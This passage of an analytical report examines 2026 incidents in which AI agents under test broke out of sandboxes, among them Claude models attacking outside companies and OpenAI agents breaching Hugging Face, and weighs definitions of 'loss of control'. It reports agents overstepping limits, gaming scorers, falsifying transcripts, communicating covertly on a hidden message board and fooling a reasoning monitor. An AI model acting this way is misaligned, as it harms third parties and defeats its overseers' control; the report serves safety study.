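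The claim that an agent went rogue could therefore help a company in some cases and hurt it in others. If it means that nobody at the company intended the intrusion, and the records support this, it may be a good defence to a hacking charge. It would help much less against the FTC, which does not have to prove that a company meant to harm anyone. In an FTC case, the agent's departure from its instructions could even count against the company as evidence of inadequate controls.

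Hacking law has little bearing on the three deletions themselves. Each agent was working for the owner of the data or system it deleted and used access that the owner's account or staff already had. Contract, negligence or product liability law would fit claims over such losses better. Crane wrote in his post that he had contacted lawyers, but he did not specify there which company he might sue.

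## Anthropic's 2026 test breaches: from misconfiguration to misalignment

Between January and July 2026, Claude models that Anthropic was testing broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Anthropic published three accounts of these breaches within six weeks. In July it mainly blamed the test setup, and by September it was calling the models' behaviour misaligned.

Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A contractor, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic did not tell the model which systems it was allowed to attack. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products.

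Anthropic began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic eventually found four incidents.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository and used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Called the internet a simulation | The session timed out |
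| An internal research model | Broke into a company's systems after its practice target had shut down | Called the internet a replica, then recognised a real company | The model stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and copied its data | Recognised a real company but usually treated it as part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
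| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise | The model used up its allowance of text |

The repository removed the Mythos 5 software within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new software for threats.

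### Three accounts in six weeks

The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July and covered three of the four incidents. Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it saw no perfectly sharp line between the two. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Its main reason was that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated, because Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. However, it wrote that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing the software fell short of ideal behaviour.

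On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a test. Anthropic's response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), still focused on testing and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

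Anthropic changed its diagnosis on 31 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the company's own incidents and the UK case to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said only that the models "may have" interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation.

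Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added the fourth incident and dropped most of the caution. It named the two problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" and called the models' actions misaligned. Anthropic also wrote that in July it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had relied only on what Claude said it believed. It still called the configuration error the "proximate cause", and said this error had exposed "a second failure in the form of misaligned behavior".

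The noze commentary *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says that the September assessment contradicts the July explanation, but it contradicts only part of it. Anthropic withdrew its claim that the models had sincerely and reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which had been the main reason for playing down the role of alignment. It never changed its account of how the models reached the internet.

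In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped once it recognised a real target. In September, Anthropic weakened the case for that optimism by reporting that it had restarted the model from the same point many times, and the model had backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of the attempts.

The meaning of "alignment failure" also seems to have shifted. According to both accounts, no model pursued a goal of its own. In July, Anthropic gave this as a reason to see the incidents as operational. In September, it called the models misaligned even though they had kept to their assigned task. The later usage covers unwanted actions as well as unwanted aims. By that standard, the July criticism of Mythos 5 already described misalignment without using the word.

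### The search and the reruns

For the July account, Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs. The search missed some transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), including the record of the fourth incident. Anthropic found that incident in August while gathering files for METR, the outside research group it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

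Using Claude as the reviewer may be a weakness, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5's written reasoning could mislead a monitor built on another Claude model. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could see the reasoning, and about 50 per cent when Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed it the rest of the transcript. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident despite this reasoning.

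Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It never tested this conclusion systematically. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the items to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1 per cent in the original run. The model could apparently interpret the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so during the task.

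In more informative experiments, Anthropic went back to chosen points in a transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. One such point was just before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the software. When the edits there gave stronger signs of a real system, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its actions hardly changed. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at either the real repository or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

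If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, weakening it should have changed the behaviour. But part of the July explanation still holds. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route. In 22 per cent of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The reminder stopped the model in 90 per cent of reruns when it came just before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction. In July the company had thought a clear statement of scope in the original prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The experiment makes this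 less certain, although an instruction given before the model had settled on a plan might influence it for longer.

The other models reasoned differently. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before it reached the wrong answer. It labelled 31 per cent of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy labelled 66 per cent as real. Each time Anthropic questioned it about this, it conceded at least some bias.

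By contrast, when Opus 4.7 was asked at various points in the attack, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, but 75 per cent of the time it wrongly said that it was authorised to access the company's system. A notice on the target's system that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the target from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. "Biased reasoning" therefore fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7, whose main failing was that it almost never asked who had given permission.

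The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work because of a second configuration error, this one in Anthropic's harness. The model then kept going and broke into an outside machine. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and is less worried about it.

### Why Anthropic found no attempt at concealment

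Anthropic reported that no model tried to hide evidence of its actions, evade oversight or work with other agents. Anthropic relied mainly on the transcripts, which record each action alongside the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Mythos 5 wrote down its doubts about the simulation and its reasons for dismissing them. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

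A model can misreport what it believes even when it does not hide its actions, and the evidence on this point is less reassuring. Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time when the question described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

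The company also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated, 44 came with an internal signal that the surroundings were real. These tools can produce wrong descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found a similar mixture in the research model. At one point, that model seemed to be building reasons to continue after it had established that its internet access was real.

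### How both causes can be true

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That makes the configuration error a cause. To find out whether the model was also a cause, we can keep the situation the same and change the model.

Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript, up to the moment of decision, to other models and again to Mythos 5. Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time, while Mythos 5 declined in only about 23 per cent of attempts. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12 per cent for Sonnet 5. These percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke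 bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they concluded that the exercise was simulated.

The result varied by situation. In the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the original model began attacking its neighbours on the network.

In the UK case, the internet connection was deliberate, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain the unsanctioned actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI ran the same challenge 122 times across several models, including Mythos 5, and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, so they occurred in only one of the 79 runs with other models. Those models may have differed from Mythos 5 in ability as well as in inclination.

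*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the UK test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

In Avizienis and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's incidents involved at least two faults, both dormant at first. One was the open connection, which became active when a model used it. The other was the model's tendency to press on, which became active when the model had a live network and a task it could not finish by permitted means. The set-up could also make that tendency harmless. When Anthropic told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of losing its target.

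The missing statement of scope makes it harder to call the models' behaviour "misalignment". "You do not have internet access" describes the environment but doesn't forbid anything, so a model that went online did not break an explicit rule. In the terms of the ISO standard for road vehicles, this was an insufficiency of specification. Anthropic now requires outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Without such an instruction, its judgement that the models were misaligned depends on what it thinks a well-behaved model should have worked out for itself. That judgement is easy to defend for Mythos 5, which had written that the act would be wrong on the real internet, but harder to defend for Opus 4.7, whose fictional target shared a name with the real company.

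### What depends on the label

If the cause was a misconfiguration, the people to question are those who built and checked the test environment, at Irregular but also at Anthropic. In July, Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. The remedies are fairly quick. Anthropic now asks outside testers to isolate their environments by default, check the isolation before each test, confirm that the challenge can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen.

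If the cause was misalignment, the questions are about training, which is Anthropic's work and not Irregular's. The September assessment describes a training decision that readers of the July account would have had no reason to ask about. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without some early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

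Anthropic did not find a single root cause. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. Bias alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 stood out, because the older Opus 4.6 scored worse on the same scale yet did something severely harmful in only 21 per cent of the simulated exercises. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks also contributed, because they can reward a model for cheating. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for various problems.

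The label also implies how far the danger extends. Closing a connection makes a misconfigured test safe, but a tendency acquired in training remains wherever the model is used. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack and its normal safeguards are on. However, its simulations also covered ordinary software and data work, using tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of its environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in about 59 per cent of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

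### Outside views and METR's investigation

Some commentators put containment first. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, an analysis of the UK case, argued that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own" and that testers can easily set them up to attack, and it called restricting internet access the first line of defence. This is sensible advice for anyone running such a test, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions when other models faced the same challenge.

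At the other extreme, TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) used "rogue" in its headline two days after the August account. The word fits these incidents poorly if it implies that the models had abandoned their assignments, because they were pursuing those assignments too hard, and one had repeatedly tried to stop.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and separately investigates why the model behaved as it did. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or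 because the models recognise that they are being tested.

So far, nearly all the evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models, ran the tests and chose what to publish, though it released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. Anthropic's September diagnosis was less flattering to its product than the July one, which is some reason to take it seriously. However, Anthropic also cited the incidents to support its call for the industry to slow the development of advanced AI.

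METR's investigation could provide a more independent account. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks from early September, with an option to extend. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December 2026.

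In a separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's general claims about risk, using only its internal report from August. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they did not have the access that Anthropic has promised for the investigation of the incidents.

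## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach: what "loss of control" means

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A United Nations panel presented the breach as a warning that humans could lose control of AI. "Loss of control" describes the situation of the people in charge, whereas the terms Anthropic used for its own test breaches, misconfiguration and misalignment, refer to causes. Whether OpenAI had already lost control of its agents depends on how "loss of control" is defined.

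### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI runs its agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's actions can affect. During training in May and June, it meant to keep many of these agents isolated from the internet and from each other. Some got around both limits through an internal service that supplied software packages. They left notes for one another there, and on 26 May one agent used the service to reach the internet.

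A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. But the leaders who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July did not know about the message board or see its significance. Their staff closed some security holes and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a practice program to reach the flag. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and some were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

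Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce flags without solving the exercises. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

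The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The attack wound down after many of the runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why they ended. Between 13 and 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. OpenAI stopped the activity, but its response began 11 days after the new board appeared and about a week after the attack on Hugging Face had begun to die down.

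METR's evidence has limits. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. They left much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the events in May or the attack on OpenAI's own network, so the account of those comes from OpenAI.

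### What each party called it

The parties and their critics chose different terms:

- **OpenAI** called it "an unprecedented incident" in a July statement to Fortune (2026). In August it called the breach a "warning shot" and the agents' actions "misaligned". It mentioned loss of control only as something that models this capable could make possible.
- **Hugging Face's** chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it the "first autonomous agent cyber attack", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.
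- **METR** called it a "hacking incident" and an "attack".
- **The UN's scientific panel** called it "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one possible route to losing human control.
- **Three academic critics of the panel** called it "corporate misbehavior".

"Attack" describes what Hugging Face experienced, but in Avizienis and colleagues' scheme an attack needs a malicious objective, and trying to pass a test doesn't fit that description well. Delangue could reasonably call the incident a "first" in July, but Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems as early as January. "Warning shot" is a little generous to OpenAI, because it implies a deliberate miss and Hugging Face was actually breached.

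The panel's phrase comes from the web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published on 21 September. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio argued that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue that goal, and worked in surroundings that let it do so. He said that all three conditions had come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory.

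The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its graver lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It said that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

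In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that this framing presents a familiar failure of secure design and oversight as a technical mystery. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces its rules. They want the law to hold the company liable, and they see no need to justify action by citing a contested risk of catastrophe.

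They also criticise the brief's language. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but then describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. It also attributes the package service's failure to "agent activity" and leaves out the company that ran the service.

OpenAI's own account supports the charge of poor oversight. The company was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the panel did address this, listing the neglect of basic security first among its lessons. Tucker and colleagues also overstate their case when they say the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do, since some agents that found the message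 board refused to join in, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical".

The term "loss of control" also doesn't have to excuse OpenAI. People who lose control of a car or a dog are usually responsible for the damage, often because they lost control. The term shifts attention away from the company only if a writer doesn't say who was supposed to be in control.

### How much must be lost, and for how long

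Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They focused on two that came out of wide consultation. The International AI Safety Report's 2025 edition describes scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to the risk that people will lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

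The UN panel's definition, which is close to the Code's, applies when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". Bengio put his name to this standard and also led the International AI Safety Report, which uses a quite different one.

The breach does not meet the report's definition. For part of July, nobody was supervising what the agents were doing together, so they were arguably outside anyone's control. But there was a clear path to regaining control, because OpenAI could end the test runs, and it did so when it discovered the problem.

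Whether the Hugging Face breach counts as loss of control under the Code and the panel's definition depends on how one reads "or". Someone who "cannot read or write" can do neither. If "or" works the same way here, people have lost control only when they can no longer do any of the three things listed, and the breach doesn't count because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. The definitions can also be read to mean that losing any one of the three abilities is enough, which is how Stix and colleagues read the Code. They suggest that the Code could already cover a model that cheats on a test, or a coding agent that wipes a database after being told to change nothing, as Replit's did. On this reading the breach clearly counts, because OpenAI managed neither to direct its agents nor to confine them.

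The word "ability" raises a further problem, because on 11 July OpenAI had the technical means to end the runs, but the people who could have done so did not know they had a reason to. A driver who has fallen asleep still has working brakes, but few people would say he is in control of the car. The word "reliably" may be meant to cover such cases. If so, OpenAI's record is poor, because 54 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the day it began stopping runs. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to resist being stopped, but by then they had administrator access to a cluster that supported its virtual machines, which might have made them harder to stop if they had resisted.

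Stix and colleagues also collected broader and narrower definitions of loss of control. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which the agents plainly did. The Gladstone Action Plan, a set of policy proposals, requires a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", and the agents were not that capable.

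### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale. They rank events by *severity*, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three degrees:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- A *bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
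- A *strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

To set the boundaries, they searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They drew the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, a figure based on the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes damage close to that scale, so the Hugging Face breach would be a deviation.

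That verdict is less informative than it looks, because Stix and colleagues could not measure persistence separately and used the same cost estimate for both scales. Their method would rate an event that did little damage as easy to stop, even if it was very hard to stop. Damage and persistence may well have differed in the breach, since the damage seems to have been modest but the activity went on for days without OpenAI noticing.

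It is also unclear whether a deviation is a loss of control. Stix and colleagues list deviation as one of three degrees of loss of control, but they leave "loss of control" out of its name and warn against "crying wolf" over events that fall short of it. None of their 12 scenarios is a deviation, since even the least costly would cost $30 billion. The literature they reviewed was about disasters, and they added deviation, the category the breach belongs to, as a less severe degree.

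| Definition | Did OpenAI lose control? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | It had a clear way to regain control |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if losing one ability is enough; no, if all must be lost | It could not reliably direct the agents but could shut them down |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The same | The same; the panel itself calls the breach a warning of a loss |
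| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents went beyond their intended scope |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | Any departure from a system's safety limits counts |
| Stix and colleagues | A deviation, the lowest degree | The harm was limited and OpenAI could contain it |

Losses of control also differ in their trigger. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved the alignment problem. The breach falls mainly under misalignment. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the breach: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board.

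The evidence is mixed on whether the agents worked against their overseers or slipped out of their control by accident. METR found that agents had studied how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. This behaviour was adversarial, but METR traces it to the agents' mistaken assumption that the scorer would read the transcripts, so its purpose was to get a passing grade. Nobody at OpenAI intended any of this, and in that sense the loss of control was accidental regardless of how the agents behaved.

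### What control is

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), dated the day after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, makes the more basic objection that writers on loss of control rarely define control, so it is unclear what is being lost. The paper defines control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to come about anyway.

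On this view, control is about getting what one wants, and power over other things is only a means to it. One of their examples is a farmer who brings in a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. They argue that discussions of AI often blur this distinction. Writers describe people losing control of an AI system and imply that people will then lose what they care about, without always explaining why. AI could also cause enough disruption that people lose those things even though no AI system has gained control of anything.

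They list four things that anyone in control needs, and these can be checked against the breach:

- **The ability to set and change goals.** OpenAI kept this. It decided what the tests were for and could call them off.
- **A working control loop**, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. OpenAI's loop failed at sensing, because its monitors were not running on these tests and the signs from late May did not reach the right people. Once an alert arrived, the company acted the same day.
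- **Requisite variety**, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents combined several previously unknown security flaws to get past it.
- **Sufficient alignment** between the goals of the whole and those of its parts. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and credentials for the group.

This is more useful to an investigator than a yes or no, because each item needs a different fix. Better monitoring would help with the second and stronger isolation with the third, but neither would change what the agents pursue.

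The definition also covers Hugging Face. Hugging Face had never controlled the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems, so a definition limited to people's control over an AI system would not apply to it. According to Chin and colleagues, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Hugging Face wanted to keep its servers and private data secure, and for a few days it could not. OpenAI lost control of a test but not of the company, and humanity's control over its own future was hardly affected.

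The drawback of this definition is that it makes loss of control old and common. Chin and colleagues accept this, noting that the potential for such losses has long existed and does not require superintelligent machines. But a shop that cannot stop thieves from taking its stock would also have lost some control by their definition. A term this broad can't serve as a warning and would be of little use in a law that requires companies to report losses of control.

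They answer that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. That is reasonable, but it makes the meaning of "loss of control" depend mostly on the level. Anyone deciding how worried to be still needs to know how important the lost goal was and whether people can recover it, which is close to what Stix and colleagues mean by severity and persistence.

### Trying and succeeding

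Both approaches describe the position people are in after something has gone wrong. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, measures something narrower, the chance that an agent will produce an effect outside the limits its operator set. At each step of a run, he divides that chance into two factors:

chance of overstepping = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed

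In this sense, an agent "tries" whenever it directs an action at something outside its limits, whatever its reasons, so the formula doesn't imply anything about the agent's intentions.

| | Agent tries | Environment lets it succeed | Agent oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent, weak barriers | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Persistent agent, strong barriers | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both agents overstep in 5 per cent of steps, so they look equally safe in a report that gives only this rate. If the barriers failed completely and the agents kept behaving as before, the first would overstep in 10 per cent of steps and the second in 50 per cent. The dispute over Anthropic's incidents was largely about the chance that an agent attempts to overstep, which misalignment raises, and the chance that an attempt succeeds, which a misconfiguration raises.

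Bouke warns that the formula does not cleanly separate the agent's contribution from the environment's. What an agent tries depends on its tools and on whether earlier attempts were blocked, and its chance of success depends on what it tries. A persistent agent that learned the barriers held might try less often, or look for better ways around them.

The risk also grows as a run continues. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of overstepping at each step and nothing else ends the run, its chance of overstepping within ten steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If it also has a 10 per cent chance of giving up safely at each step, the ten-step risk falls to about 27 per cent. However long the run is allowed to last, the risk cannot exceed 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or one third, because most runs will end in a safe stop first.

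An agent can't finish an impossible task within the rules, so it matters more that the agent can stop safely. OpenAI reported that its agents rarely gave up, and it now plans to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping.

Using more agents increases the risk. If each of 1,200 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of overstepping, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one did so would be about 70 per cent. OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so they were not independent. Bouke treats the figure for independent agents as a baseline and proposes experiments to measure how much sharing increases the risk.

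### Bouke's audit

Bouke then checked whether published evidence is good enough to estimate these chances. He audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent had an effect outside its limits. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. In 19 incidents, the environment had an open route to the internet.

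People mostly write incident reports after an agent has got through, so failed attempts are largely missing from the record. The record therefore doesn't establish that weak barriers are the main problem. Bouke acknowledges this gap and says that the incident record can't be used to estimate either factor. The 20 cases show that permissive environments were needed for the harm, but they don't show how often agents tried.

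Thirteen incident reports described an agent that carried on instead of stopping, and five did not mention stopping. One of the remaining four incidents involved the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whose command for ending the task did not work. Bouke records that model's attempts to stop separately from successful stops, so that a fault in the test software does not count as persistence by the model.

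At least six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits. OpenAI's figures are the best evidence that this matters. The 198 exercises that no model had solved made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board, and the other 700 made up 7 per cent. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). This ratio measures discussion rather than attacks, and an unsolved exercise may still be solvable.

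Of the 102 evaluations, 87 recorded whether an agent overstepped its limits or broke its specification, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. Seventy-nine did not distinguish an agent that ran out of time or attempts from one that failed. No evaluation published everything needed to estimate the full model.

A few studies reported both attempts and successes. In one, a model attempted a prohibited action in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended in success. In another, a model made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs (92 per cent) and succeeded in three (12 per cent). The second model tried more often but succeeded less often, although these figures count whole runs, not individual steps.

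Letting agents flag a task for a human also seems to reduce cheating. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of one group of tasks without this option and 9 per cent with it. Bouke cautions that the result does not show why. The option may have given the model a way to stop, or made it less inclined to cheat in the first place.

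Some of the audit's counts are more reliable than others. A second reader of the same incident reports agreed with the first in 86 per cent of cases on whether several agents had coordinated, but in only 55 per cent on whether the task was feasible. Most of the disagreements about feasibility were over whether a report contained enough information to judge. The finding about impossible tasks therefore depends on the least reliable part of the coding, though OpenAI's figures support it independently.

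Bouke wants incident reports to state whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits, whether it had a way to stop, and what let it get past those limits. He also wants evaluations to record blocked attempts as well as successful ones. In a test it built after the breach, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Readers can't tell from that figure alone how much of the improvement came from fewer attempts and how much from better barriers, which a record of blocked attempts would help show.

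## Counting incidents: the UK Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory had counted 1,664 incidents by 9 August 2026, compared with 22 in Bouke's audit, because it collects them from posts by AI users on the social network X rather than from published reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, runs the project with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the Observatory's method and reports its first five months of results.

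The UK Loss of Control Observatory describes the same screenshots in three ways that imply different claims. It calls the events it counts "scheming-related incidents" in its text and "misalignment incidents" in its charts, while its name suggests losses of control.

### From a post to an incident

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, where "covert" means concealing actions, aims or abilities from human oversight. An event that is only covert or only misaligned counts as "scheming-related", and a single unwanted action is enough for misalignment. The log can therefore include a case in which an agent openly deletes files against its instructions.

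For the period from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, they found incidents in four steps:

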